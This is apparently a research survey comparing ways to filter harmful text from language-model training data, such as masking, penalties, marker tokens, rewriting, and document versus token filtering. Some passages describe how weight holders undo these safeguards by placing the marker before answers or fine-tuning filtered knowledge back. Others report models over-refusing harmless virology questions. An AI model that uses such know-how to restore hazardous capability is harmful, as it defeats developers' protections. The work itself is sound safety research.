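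$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big[(1-l_t)\log p_t + l_t\,f(p_t)\Big]$$

The developer chooses the function $f$. In ordinary training, $f(p_t)$ is $\log p_t$, so the label makes no difference. Loss masking sets $f$ to zero. A common penalty, called unlikelihood, sets it to $\log(1-p_t)$:

$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(1-l_t)\log p_t$$

$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big[(1-l_t)\log p_t + l_t\log(1-p_t)\Big]$$

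With masking, the harmful tokens add nothing to the loss, but they still affect training because the model uses them to predict the harmless tokens that follow. Training therefore adjusts how the model represents the harmful passage whenever that improves those predictions. In the historian's essay, the model would not be trained to write the leaflet, but it would learn to use the leaflet to predict the historian's reply.

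With the unlikelihood penalty, a token labeled harmful adds 2.3 to the sum if the model gave it a 90% chance, but only 0.001 if the model gave it a 0.1% chance. The penalty therefore falls mostly on tokens that the model expects. When the label covers a whole sentence of propaganda, the largest penalties usually fall on harmless words like "of" and "the", because they are the most predictable.

Cutting and token removal also leave the harmful tokens out of the loss. Unlike masking, they change $p_t$ for the harmless tokens, because the model predicts those tokens without the passage in its context.

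### Cutting the passage out

If a developer cuts the hazardous paragraph from the chemistry article, the rest still makes sense. At worst, a later sentence refers to "this process" when the description of the process is gone.

Cutting the leaflet does more damage to the essay. The sentence that introduces the leaflet now runs straight into the one that calls its figures invented. When the historian repeats one of those figures, the model has to predict a number it could have copied from the leaflet, so training rewards it for guessing. Replacing the leaflet with a placeholder marks the gap, so the model doesn't learn that an introduction leads directly to a rebuttal, but the figure is still missing. A developer would also leave the placeholder out of the loss, since the model would otherwise learn to write placeholders.

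Developers have already cut passages from pretraining data on a large scale. According to Wang, Finlayson and colleagues in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025), the developers of Dolma, the open dataset used to train the first OLMo models, removed either whole documents or only the harmful spans. For toxicity, they used a small classifier that scores each sentence separately. Wang and colleagues object that this kind of filtering can damage the integrity of documents and leaves models with little exposure to harmful text.

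Cutting passages is easier to justify when they are noise, because the rest of the document seldom refers to them. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that deletes lines containing any of eleven kinds of boilerplate from web pages. If this removes more than 5% of a document's tokens, the pipeline drops the whole document, because what remains may no longer be coherent.

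The team compared several versions of the pipeline on the same web data. A version with the usual document filters, including C4's blocklist, kept 23.4 billion tokens. Adding line deletion reduced this to 21.0 billion. The final version dropped the blocklist, relied more on deleting lines and kept 27.2 billion tokens. The team then trained models with 530 million parameters on 10.6 billion tokens from each version. Their overall benchmark scores were 44.24, 44.68 and 45.45, so the version that kept the most text also scored highest. This is good evidence that a developer can clean web pages without dropping so many of them. But the final version also had six additional line rules, so deleting lines instead of whole documents may not account for all of the improvement.

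If a harm filter used the same 5% rule, it would keep the chemistry article, which loses 3% of its tokens, and drop the historian's essay, which loses 20%. Such a limit makes sense for documents that become incoherent when passages are removed, but it would also drop the critical writing that quotes harmful material most fully.

### Masking and penalising toxic sentences

Wang and colleagues wanted a model that recognises toxic text without producing it. Their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), uses the masked loss or the unlikelihood loss described above.

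They took the open model OLMo 1B shortly before the end of its pretraining and repeated the last 1,020 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. In those steps they replaced some of the original documents with about 212 million tokens (5% of the total) of Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. OLMo suited the experiment because it had been trained on little toxic text.

The team used Dolma's classifier to score every Reddit sentence from 0 to 1. They counted sentences below 0.0001 as not toxic, those above 0.99 as definitely toxic, and the rest as possibly toxic. All the documents had failed the filter, but 46% of their tokens were in sentences that counted as not toxic and only 16% were in definitely toxic ones. Dropping these mixed-content documents would have removed a lot of harmless text.

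The table shows how the team treated each kind of sentence. The last column gives each model's perplexity on new, non-toxic Reddit text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Not toxic (97 million tokens) | Possibly toxic (81 million) | Definitely toxic (34 million) | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
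| Low-risk baseline | Trained | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | Trained | Trained | Trained | 17.41 |
| Masked | Trained | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | Trained | Trained | Penalised | 17.91 |

The control is the original OLMo, which finished its training on the ordinary Dolma text. It is in effect what a developer gets by replacing all the Reddit documents with other text, though Wang and colleagues don't describe it as a document filter. The low-risk baseline is close to cutting, because it trained on the same documents with every suspicious sentence removed.

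The team measured how toxic the models' output was by having them continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective API. To measure how well the models recognized toxicity, it trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity and tested how well it separated toxic from non-toxic comments. The team ran each method three times.

The toxic baseline produced by far the most toxic text. The control produced the least, but it and the low-risk baseline were the worst at recognising toxicity. Both SLUNG models recognised toxicity better than even the toxic baseline, and their output was much less toxic. They still had the best combinations of low toxicity and good recognition after the team trained all the models to follow instructions.

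The comparison between the control and the low-risk baseline is also useful for understanding mixed documents. Keeping the harmless sentences lowered perplexity on harmless Reddit text from 18.78 to 17.19, so the model gave a typical token about 9% more probability. This roughly tests whether the harmless remainder of a dropped document is more useful than replacement text, and here it was. The size of the gain may be misleading, though, because the low-risk baseline had seen Reddit text at the very end of its training.

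Cutting therefore recovered the harmless text but didn't help the model recognise abuse, which required keeping the toxic sentences in its input. A likely reason masking did better than ordinary training is that the model could use the toxic sentences only to predict what came after them, so training didn't push it to devote capacity to predicting the abuse itself. However, the test shows only that information about toxicity is present in the model's internal activity, and a model may not use that information when asked to moderate a comment.

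The penalty made the unlikelihood model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Its perplexity was 17.91, compared with 17.14 for the masked model, so it gave a typical token about 4% less probability. The team suggests that the penalty pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general. The large penalties on ordinary words in flagged sentences would have the same effect. None of the methods did noticeable damage on Dolma text. The team applied the penalty only to definitely toxic sentences because extending it to possibly toxic ones made the model slightly worse. Mislabeling a harmless sentence does less harm with masking, because the model only fails to learn that sentence.

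In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the number of toxic tokens among a billion training tokens from 20 million to 320 million. With more toxic text, the masked model became better at recognising toxicity, and its output also became more toxic, though much less so than with ordinary training. Masking greatly reduces how much a model learns to produce toxic text, but the model can still learn some of this from the text around the masked sentences or from toxic sentences that the classifier missed.

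### Facts learned from masked text

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that masking may be a poor choice for dangerous knowledge. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors, either normally or with the authors' names masked or penalised, and then tested it with questions about those authors.

| Training | Answers that name an author | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
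| No fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The model without fine-tuning mostly copied the names from the questions. The masked model almost never wrote a name, but it had learned many of the facts that went with the names. A developer worried about copyright or privacy would want this result.

The same thing could happen with the chemistry article. If the developer masks the hazardous paragraph, the model isn't trained to write the procedure. But a later sentence, which the classifier passes as harmless, might mention the temperature at which "this reaction" runs best. The model can still read the masked paragraph, so it can learn which reaction the temperature belongs to. If the developer removes the paragraph, the model sees the temperature without the reaction. How much this matters in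 practice has to be measured, and Rathi and Radford compared masking with removal for medical knowledge.

For the essay, the same property is an advantage, because the model can see which statistics the historian means.

### A stronger penalty

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, looked for tokens that make a model toxic rather than tokens that a classifier rates as toxic. They scored each training token by estimating how much it raised the probability of toxic completions and subtracting its effect on harmless ones. They selected the high-scoring tokens and one neighbour on each side of them, up to 2% of all tokens.

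Their penalty also differs from unlikelihood. It sets $f(p_t)$ to $-\lambda\log p_t$, where $\lambda$ controls the strength, which reverses ordinary training. The unlikelihood penalty lowers a token's score in proportion to $p_t$ and almost stops once the token is improbable. Their penalty lowers it in proportion to $1-p_t$, so the effect gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, and the loss can fall without limit. That probably explains why training became unstable when the team raised $\lambda$ above 1. The models then often repeated the same tokens indefinitely.

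The team trained models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, repeated four times. The table shows results for Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Treatment | Toxicity | Perplexity on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 20.80 |
| Drop flagged chunks of 2,048 tokens | 33.4% | 20.60 |
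| Exclude the selected tokens | 26.3% | 20.78 |
| Penalise the selected tokens | 8.5% | 21.88 |
| Penalise whole toxic chunks | 21.1% | 88.43 |

Excluding 2% of the tokens reduced toxicity more than dropping whole chunks, but the difference may be due to the selection method and not to the size of the unit. A toxicity classifier chose the chunks, whereas the token scores came from examples in the same benchmark that the team later used for testing (with different prompts).

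Excluding and penalising can be compared more directly because both treatments used the same tokens. Penalising cut toxicity by a further two thirds and raised perplexity slightly. The increase in perplexity was greater for larger models. For Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 17.83 to 23.01, which the team attributes partly to the small amount of training data.

The last row shows why a penalty needs to target small units of text. Penalising a whole chunk trains the model not to write the ordinary sentences in it, and perplexity more than quadrupled. Penalising a chunk by mistake is therefore more harmful than dropping one by mistake, which only loses some text.

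### Marking the passage

A developer can mark a harmful passage, train on it, and still influence when the model uses what it learned. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, call their version Token Inoculation. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary and placed it in front of hazardous sentences in biology papers. They then trained the model on the text as usual, but left the new token out of the loss.

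The method chose sentences by comparing the meaning of each one with two groups of examples, one about manipulating pathogens and one about clinical medicine. At the preferred threshold, it marked 40.5% of the sentences. In one passage about a virus and the immune system, it marked one sentence and left the clinical sentences on either side unmarked.

After this training, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker placed before the correct answer. They also trained it to refuse 500 of the same questions when there was no marker, and included ordinary questions and conversations. Users never get the marker, so the model should refuse their hazardous questions.

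Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the hazardous biology questions in WMDP fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong. Its average accuracy on three parts of MMLU fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. When Lee and colleagues trained the model on the same refusals without the marked answers, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 1.9%, but the MMLU average also fell, to 47.9%. That model had learned to refuse biology questions in general. It refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions, while the model trained with the marked answers refused 33.

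Most of the benefit came from fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues combined the loss of hazardous accuracy and the retention of virology accuracy into a score between 0 and 1. The full method scored 0.831. The same fine-tuning without any marking in the biology papers scored 0.701, about the same as the 0.688 of the best unlearning method they tested, so the full method's clear lead came from marking the sentences.

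The amount of marked text also mattered. When Lee and colleagues marked only 25% of the sentences, the model answered more hazardous questions. When they marked 86%, which is close to marking whole documents, it did worse on harmless virology. With open-ended questions, the best share was higher, about 64.5%, and the exact amount mattered less. In both cases, marking nearly everything worked less well than marking selected sentences within a paper.

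The method leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. If someone applied it to the chemistry article, the model would still train on the whole dangerous paragraph. In Lee and colleagues' tests, typing the marker into a question didn't help users and slightly increased refusals. But someone who has the model's weights can place the marker directly before the answer, where it appeared in training, or remove the refusals with more training. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for models that stay on the developer's servers. The filter in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, was meant to keep the knowledge out of the model.

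In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested a marker's effect on dispositions in a model with 120 billion parameters. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that produces a chatbot, they used synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly in a special mode, named by a new token, and behave normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sports advice with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token.

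The model gave risky advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model with similar instructions but no midtraining. On a broader set of tests for bad behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Like Lee and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues had left the marker out of the loss. When they included it, the model also learned to write the marker and became markedly less safe, though they don't know why.

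However, telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the token, raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. The method did not work on a smaller model and had mixed results on a larger one. Instructing the model during fine-tuning to give bad advice, as in inoculation prompting, worked at least as well overall. The marker appeared in synthetic documents and instructions, not beside passages of web text, so the study is only indirect evidence about marking a passage in an article.

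### Why ordinary warnings may fail

The effect of leaving the marker out of the loss suggests a partial explanation for the failure of written warnings. This is an inference from separate studies, not a result that any of them reports. Let $w$ be a warning and $h$ a harmful text. The probability that a model produces $h$ is:

$$P(h) = P(w)\,P(h \mid w) + \big(1-P(w)\big)\,P(h \mid \text{no } w)$$

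Training on harmful text that follows a warning raises $P(h \mid w)$, the probability of harmful text $h$ given the warning $w$. If the loss includes the warning like ordinary text, training also raises $P(w)$, so the model can produce a warning on its own and continue with harmful text. Leaving the warning out of the loss keeps $P(w)$ low, so the model rarely generates the context that makes harmful text likely.

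This fits Enkhbayar's experiment with warnings about vulnerable code, where every model output repeated the warning format. $P(w)$ was close to 1, so all the vulnerable code came from the first term of the formula. The experiment couldn't show how often the model would have written such code without a warning. Repeating the experiment with the warnings left out of the loss would test this directly.

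The explanation doesn't fit every case. In *Believe It or Not*, models adopted plausible false claims from documents with notices and relied on those claims in answers where no notice appeared. That is the second term, which masking the notice wouldn't necessarily reduce. According to Lee and colleagues, *Believe It or Not* did use a marker that was left out of the loss, and it kept models from bringing up the claims in unrelated conversations. So a masked marker may affect when a model mentions a claim more than whether the model believes it.

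As another possible cause, O'Brien and colleagues point to other researchers' finding that models have trouble learning negated and conditional statements from documents. This might be why more midtraining didn't always help. The rate of risky advice was lowest with 300 million tokens of synthetic documents and higher with 1.8 billion. With so many examples, the model may have learned the bad behaviour better than the condition attached to it.

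A developer can also use a model's ability to predict the marker. Maini and colleagues inserted a tag at random positions in web texts that their classifier had flagged, until it made up 5% of the text. When the model later wrote a response, a search procedure compared several possible continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the tag. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the safety-pretrained model complied with 23.0% of harmful requests without this search and 8.3% with it. Adding the tag only during fine-tuning gave a rate of around 30%.

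Here the model has to learn to predict the tag, since the search uses the tag as a sign of harmful text. This only works if the developer controls how the model generates text. The tags were also placed at random throughout the flagged text, so they didn't mark which passage was harmful.

### Rewriting the passage

Rewriting could work well for the chemistry article. The rewritten paragraph could say that the factory made a toxic agent and describe what the agent did to the workers, but leave out how to make it. The article would still be coherent, and the model would lose only the technical detail that the developer wanted to withhold.

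Rewriting the leaflet is worse for the essay than cutting it out. A milder version would no longer be a quotation, and the historian would appear to be attacking claims nobody had made. If the rewriting also corrected the invented statistics, the historian would be condemning true figures as false.

Most of the evidence comes from rewriting whole texts. Maini and colleagues scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and rewrote those scoring 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. They judged that rewriting couldn't handle the worst pages, so they turned these into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then into educational texts about the harm involved. Training on the rewritten pages lowered compliance with harmful requests to 33.6%. Adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the educational texts to 23.0%.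 These additions also gave the model new examples of good behaviour, so the improvement didn't come only from changing harmful passages.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tried to change only the toxic parts of a text. They asked a language model to rewrite the text while keeping its meaning, and used a smaller model, which they had fine-tuned on hate speech, to steer it away from toxic wording. At each token, soft contrastive decoding (SoCD) compared the two models' predictions and lowered the scores of the words that the hate-speech model favored most strongly, with larger reductions where the models disagreed more. A separate step ranked several versions generated this way and chose the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and closeness in meaning to the original.

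They then fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on the rewritten texts. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 54% to 18%, compared with 42% for the best rival method they tested on this model. Most of the reduction came from using the second model, since an instruction to rewrite alone lowered the share only to 48%. Developers who only ask a model to clean up a passage may leave much of the toxicity in place, although a stronger model than the 3-billion-parameter one used here would probably do better.

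Shao and colleagues used the same classifier to choose the rewritten texts and to score the final model, which favours their method. GPT2-XL also became less fluent (its perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5) and much more repetitive (the variety of three-word phrases in its output fell by about half). The texts were short pieces of hate speech, so the experiment doesn't show how well a rewritten passage fits into a longer document.

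Rewriting can also weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and the original tone, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. This may matter little for a stray insult, but a critic who quotes a passage is often writing about its tone. A developer who rewrites passages would therefore need to treat quotations separately, for instance by masking them.

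## Experiments comparing document and token filtering on knowledge

Rathi and Radford ran the most direct test of whether a knowledge filter should act on documents or on tokens. They trained models on the same collection with no filter, with whole documents dropped, with flagged tokens masked in the loss, and with flagged tokens replaced by a placeholder (token removal). Of the three filters, token removal weakened the models most on the unwanted subject and document filtering weakened them least. Glarou and Jaggi later reran document filtering and token removal as baselines for their own method and found the same order but a smaller difference.

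### Medicine as the unwanted subject

A model small enough to train dozens of times learns too little about nerve agents to test whether a filter has removed that knowledge. Rathi and Radford therefore chose medicine as the forget domain, the subject the filter should remove. Everything else was the retain domain, which the filter should leave intact, and they watched biology most closely because it is the subject closest to medicine. They defined medicine as what might be useful in a clinic, such as symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology, and excluded psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and non-medical genetics.

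The main experiments trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In early trials on the general version of the collection, even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests, so a filter would have had little medical knowledge to remove. The models in the main experiments had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and each trained on roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of compute at its size.

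Both filters used a simple classifier on top of the same small language model, which reads text in both directions. By default, Rathi and Radford set each filter's threshold to maximize F1, which was 0.94 for documents and 0.89 for tokens. The document classifier scored higher, but its F1 was measured on whole documents, so it does not account for the harmless text that made up half of what the filter removed.

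The experiments tested what the models had learned by measuring their loss on research papers in medicine (PubMed), biology (bioRxiv) and other fields (arXiv and PhilPapers). The largest models also answered exam questions and questions of the kind people type into a search engine.

### Less damage to biology for the same effect on medicine

A document filter and a token filter could give different results simply because one is stricter, so Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds of both to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a model with 521 million parameters at each setting. At every strictness they tested, token filtering raised the biology loss less than document filtering did for the same increase in medical loss.

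Mixed-content documents account for this. To catch more medical text, a developer might lower the document filter's threshold until it removes pages that are one-tenth medical. Removing these pages discards nine harmless tokens for every medical one, and many of the harmless tokens will be about biology, because people mention medicine most often when writing about biology. A token filter can remove the medical tokens and keep the rest of the page.

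The sweep covers only one model size and measures only loss. Rathi and Radford point out that loss also somewhat favours masking, because masking stops the model from being trained to predict the kind of token it is tested on. A model might predict medical papers badly and still answer medical questions, so they also tested the largest models with questions.

### Compute slowdown

To compare the filters across model sizes, Rathi and Radford converted losses into amounts of compute. Take a model trained on filtered text with compute $C$, and let $C_b$ be the compute with which a model trained on unfiltered text reaches the same loss on medical papers. The compute slowdown is:

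$$S = \frac{C}{C_b}$$

For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. A model that costs \$7 million to train with token removal would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model that costs \$1,000 to train. With document filtering, it would match an unfiltered model that costs about \$230,000.

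These slowdowns also correspond to model sizes. When the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the filtered model has the medical ability of an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, while a slowdown of 7,000 lowers the equivalent size to about 22 million. That is smaller than the smallest model in the main series, so the 7,000 figure probably relies on extrapolating the trend of the unfiltered models. The exact figure is therefore less certain than the conclusion that the slowdown is far above 30.

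Nor does a slowdown of 7,000 mean that the model knows 7,000 times less. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in compute. If the loss of the unfiltered models fell in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss 56% higher, and a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 19% higher. (The exponent is only for illustration.)

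### Why the gap grows with scale

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models got larger, in the sense that the slowdown increased. On medical text, the loss of the filtered models fell more slowly with added compute than the loss of the unfiltered ones. If the unfiltered loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered loss is $a'C^{-\beta}$, setting the two equal gives:

$$S(C) = \left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

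The slowdown is the same at every scale when $\beta$ equals $\alpha$, but grows with compute when $\beta$ is smaller. If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, for example, using a hundred times the compute would make the slowdown ten times as large.

This only restates the trend in symbols. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, offer an explanation, based mainly on models that predict moves in chess games. They left some or all of the replies to a check out of the loss, which is loss masking for one skill. The model could still learn part of the skill from the other moves, because they show how the pieces move and attack. Let $f$ be the share of the skill's own examples that the model trains on, and let $\tau$ be what the rest of the data teaches, as a fraction of what the full set of examples would add. The training the model effectively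 gets in the skill, relative to an unfiltered model, is then:

$$\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

Early in training, $\tau$ was about 0.15. It fell to about 0.015 as the models improved, because models can learn the basics of escaping check from ordinary moves, but those moves add less and less to what they can learn from the skill's own examples. Effective training therefore fell from 13% to 1.5% for a model with none of these examples, but only from 39% to 31% for a model with 30% of them. The measured results followed the same pattern. Over most of this range, the odds that the model with no examples gave to legal escapes fell by a further factor of four relative to the unfiltered model's odds, compared with a further factor of 1.25 for the model with 30% of the examples.

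Larger models get further in training, so they reach the stage where the missing examples matter most. This would also explain why document filtering gained less from scale in Rathi and Radford's experiment. It left the medical passages in all the documents it kept, so its $f$ was well above zero, and such a filter gains little from the fall in $\tau$. However, this explanation is an inference from chess to medicine. The formula worked for check, and for the capitals of countries in a model with 7 billion parameters, without being fitted to the partly filtered models. For other skills, Marosi and Antal had to fit some of its numbers.

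They also compared document and token filtering in chess, where a program can label every position perfectly. A game with a check in it is a mixed document, because most of its moves have nothing to do with check. When both filters left the same share of replies to check in training, replacing such games with others held back skill at answering check 78% to 87% as much as masking only the replies. So the choice of unit made a fairly small difference when the filters were equally thorough. In medicine, the token filter's advantage probably comes mostly from catching far more of the unwanted text before doing too much damage elsewhere.

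Even a perfect filter doesn't remove what a model can work out from the remaining text. When Marosi and Antal trained models only on chess games without a single check, the models still picked the move actually played as the best legal reply in 65% to 68% of games, close to the 68% to 71% for fully trained models. The models trained without checks were much worse at telling which replies were legal. Similarly, after chemistry filtering, a model that has never read about a particular agent might still work out some facts about it from ordinary chemistry.

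It is also unclear how far the trend continues. Rathi and Radford suggest that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from material it looks up while working. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether larger models need more extensive filtering, since they learn more from each example. In Briakou and colleagues' translation experiments, filtering hurt the larger model less, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. At the scale of current commercial models, the effect of filtering may depend on how much of the unwanted subject can be inferred from the remaining data.

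### Exam questions and written answers

Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions from a mixture of general tests, then tested them on medical exams. All the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, from the American licensing exam. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and the medical parts of MMLU. On questions outside medicine, the two kinds of filter produced about the same scores. Token filtering slightly reduced accuracy in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities.

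These scores separate the filters much less clearly than the losses do. A model with 1.8 billion parameters doesn't score far above chance even without filtering, and once its score falls to chance, a stronger filter can't lower it any further.

Written answers could show larger differences between the models. After being trained as chatbots, the models answered common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged each answer for relevance, coherence and correctness. In the text of their paper, Rathi and Radford report that the token-filtered models were 4 times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model and 10 times less correct. The caption of their results chart gives 3 times for relevance and coherence and up to 20 times for correctness. The document-filtered model also did worse than the unfiltered model, but by a smaller margin. On general instructions, all the models did about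 equally well, with a very slight loss from filtering in a single run.

The models' answers show the difference more clearly than the multiples do. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described a toxin from bacteria in contaminated food. The document-filtered model identified the subject as food poisoning, perhaps because it had learned from passing mentions in pages that the filter had kept, but it named the wrong causes, including salmonella and toxins from fungi. The model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained with token removal described a condition in which cells divide, and apparently had not learned what "botulism" meant at all.

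Document filtering could still seriously damage a model's knowledge. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model answered that each occurs below a certain temperature. Across all the filtered models, most wrong answers were fluent and confident. That is a good outcome for a weapons filter, but in a chatbot that the public asks about health, it would be a reason to make the model refuse.

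### Undoing the filter with more training

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on the subject that was filtered out. Rathi and Radford simulated this adversarial fine-tuning by training each model on PubMed papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They chose the learning rate that reached that level fastest, so that a badly tuned attack wouldn't make a filter look stronger than it was.

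The experiments also compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method applied to a finished unfiltered model. RMU trains the model to produce random internal activity on the unwanted subject while leaving its activity on other text alone. In the largest models, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many, almost nine times the number for document filtering.

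The difference between removal and masking is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that a model can learn facts from masked text. Facts learned this way would give an attacker a head start, so a developer worried about attackers with access to the weights has a strong reason to prefer removal.

The RMU results also show that a bad score before the attack is a poor guide to how well a safeguard will last. RMU's medical loss started about three times as high as token removal's but fell sharply within a couple of training steps, because the knowledge was still in the model and only had to be made accessible again. In the chess experiments by Marosi and Antal, models that had never trained on a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had learned and then lost it, even when both started from the same score.

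But Marosi and Antal estimate that undoing the filtering in Rathi and Radford's experiment took under 0.2% of the pretraining tokens, and that this share fell as the models grew. So filtering held a larger model back further, and an attacker could undo it with relatively less text. Greater general ability can explain both findings. A more capable model would have learned more from the missing examples. It has also learned more of the grammar, biology and reasoning that medical text relies on, so it needs fewer examples once it is trained on them.

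Marosi and Antal checked that the saving wasn't just due to larger models learning anything faster. They taught chess models either the real way to escape check or a scrambled rule of equal difficulty. Models trained from scratch needed nearly the same number of tokens to learn either rule. Models that already played chess, but hadn't trained on replies to check, needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. The saving also appeared at a larger scale with document filtering. A 7-billion-parameter model had trained on only 3% of the usual documents about Rust, a programming language. Once it could train on the rest, it made up half of its deficit in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level from scratch.

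Filtering also works better when it starts early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that masking only during the last 60% of training was about ten times less effective than masking throughout. A developer who filters only the final, higher-quality stage of pretraining would lose most of the benefit. Rathi and Radford also see an advantage in this, because a developer could filter throughout, offer that model to the public, and then train the missing subject back into a separate copy for vetted users without starting from scratch.

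### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Removing knowledge of a subject might make a model harder to control on that subject. For example, a model has to recognise a medical question to refuse it. Earlier experiments with toxicity give some support to this concern, since models whose training data contained less abuse were worse at recognising it.

Rathi and Radford trained their chatbots to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests normally, then tested them on new examples of both. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The masked model refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one and also answered ordinary requests normally. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests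 almost as often as medical ones, so it had learned to refuse but not which requests to refuse.

They explain the success of token removal by the fact that medicine is a subject, whereas abuse is a style. A model trained with removal has hardly ever seen medical terms, so it only has to distinguish unfamiliar terms from familiar ones to refuse medical questions. Abuse consists largely of words that the model knows from harmless contexts, so filtering out abusive text doesn't make them unfamiliar. The result therefore doesn't contradict the toxicity experiments, and it gives no reason to expect a toxicity filter to make refusals easier.

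Experiments in models with 61 million parameters showed a limit to this explanation. They attempted to use each model's internal activity to distinguish medical text from other text, and then neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Token-filtered models did about as well as the others on the first task but clearly worse on the second. Everything in the forget domain is equally unfamiliar to them. If a developer filtered out all virology text, the model could learn to refuse virology questions, but it would be hard to teach it to answer questions about vaccines while refusing those about weapons.

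The explanation accounts for the effects of token removal better than for the failure of document filtering. The internal activity of the document-filtered models also distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as that of the unfiltered models, so they had the information they needed. Perhaps they knew too little about medicine to recognize it as a subject, but too much for it to stand out as unfamiliar. The failure also depended partly on the form of the refusal. When the models refused with a single special token instead of a written sentence, the document-filtered model refused fewer ordinary requests, though it still did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical ones. One pretrained model of each kind isn't enough to conclude that document filtering generally makes refusals worse.

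### A second comparison

Glarou and Jaggi copied much of this set-up for *DETER*, including the definition of medicine, the training collection and the range of model designs. They trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters with their document filter and with token removal, then fine-tuned the models on PubMed papers until each matched the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to exam questions, compared with no filter, and how many tokens of fine-tuning it took to undo that increase.

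| Parameters | Filter | Medicine | Biology | Tokens to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | +1.36 | +0.43 | 0.13 million |
| 113 million | Token | +2.40 | +0.77 | 0.16 million |
| 224 million | Document | +1.26 | +0.30 | 0.12 million |
| 224 million | Token | +2.54 | +0.69 | 0.18 million |
| 521 million | Document | +1.37 | +0.42 | 0.12 million |
| 521 million | Token | +2.64 | +0.73 | 0.18 million |
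| 1.03 billion | Document | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| 1.03 billion | Token | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |

At the largest model size, token filtering reduced the probability of a typical token in a correct medical answer by about 95%, and document filtering reduced it by about 72%. Undoing token filtering also took 2.16 times as much text as undoing document filtering. The effect of token filtering on medical knowledge grew with model size, while the effect of document filtering stayed about the same. This fits the idea that a filter gains less from scale when it lets more of the targeted content through.

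However, at 1.03 billion parameters, token filtering raised the loss on ordinary retained web text by 0.06, while document filtering lowered it by 0.02. Although both filters acted on 20% of the tokens, they were not necessarily equally strict. In the smallest model's data, the threshold with the best F1 would have hidden only 9.2% of the tokens, so a filter that hides 20% must hide a lot of text that is only marginally medical. Glarou and Jaggi had chosen the token filter's strictness to compare it with their own method, not with document filtering.

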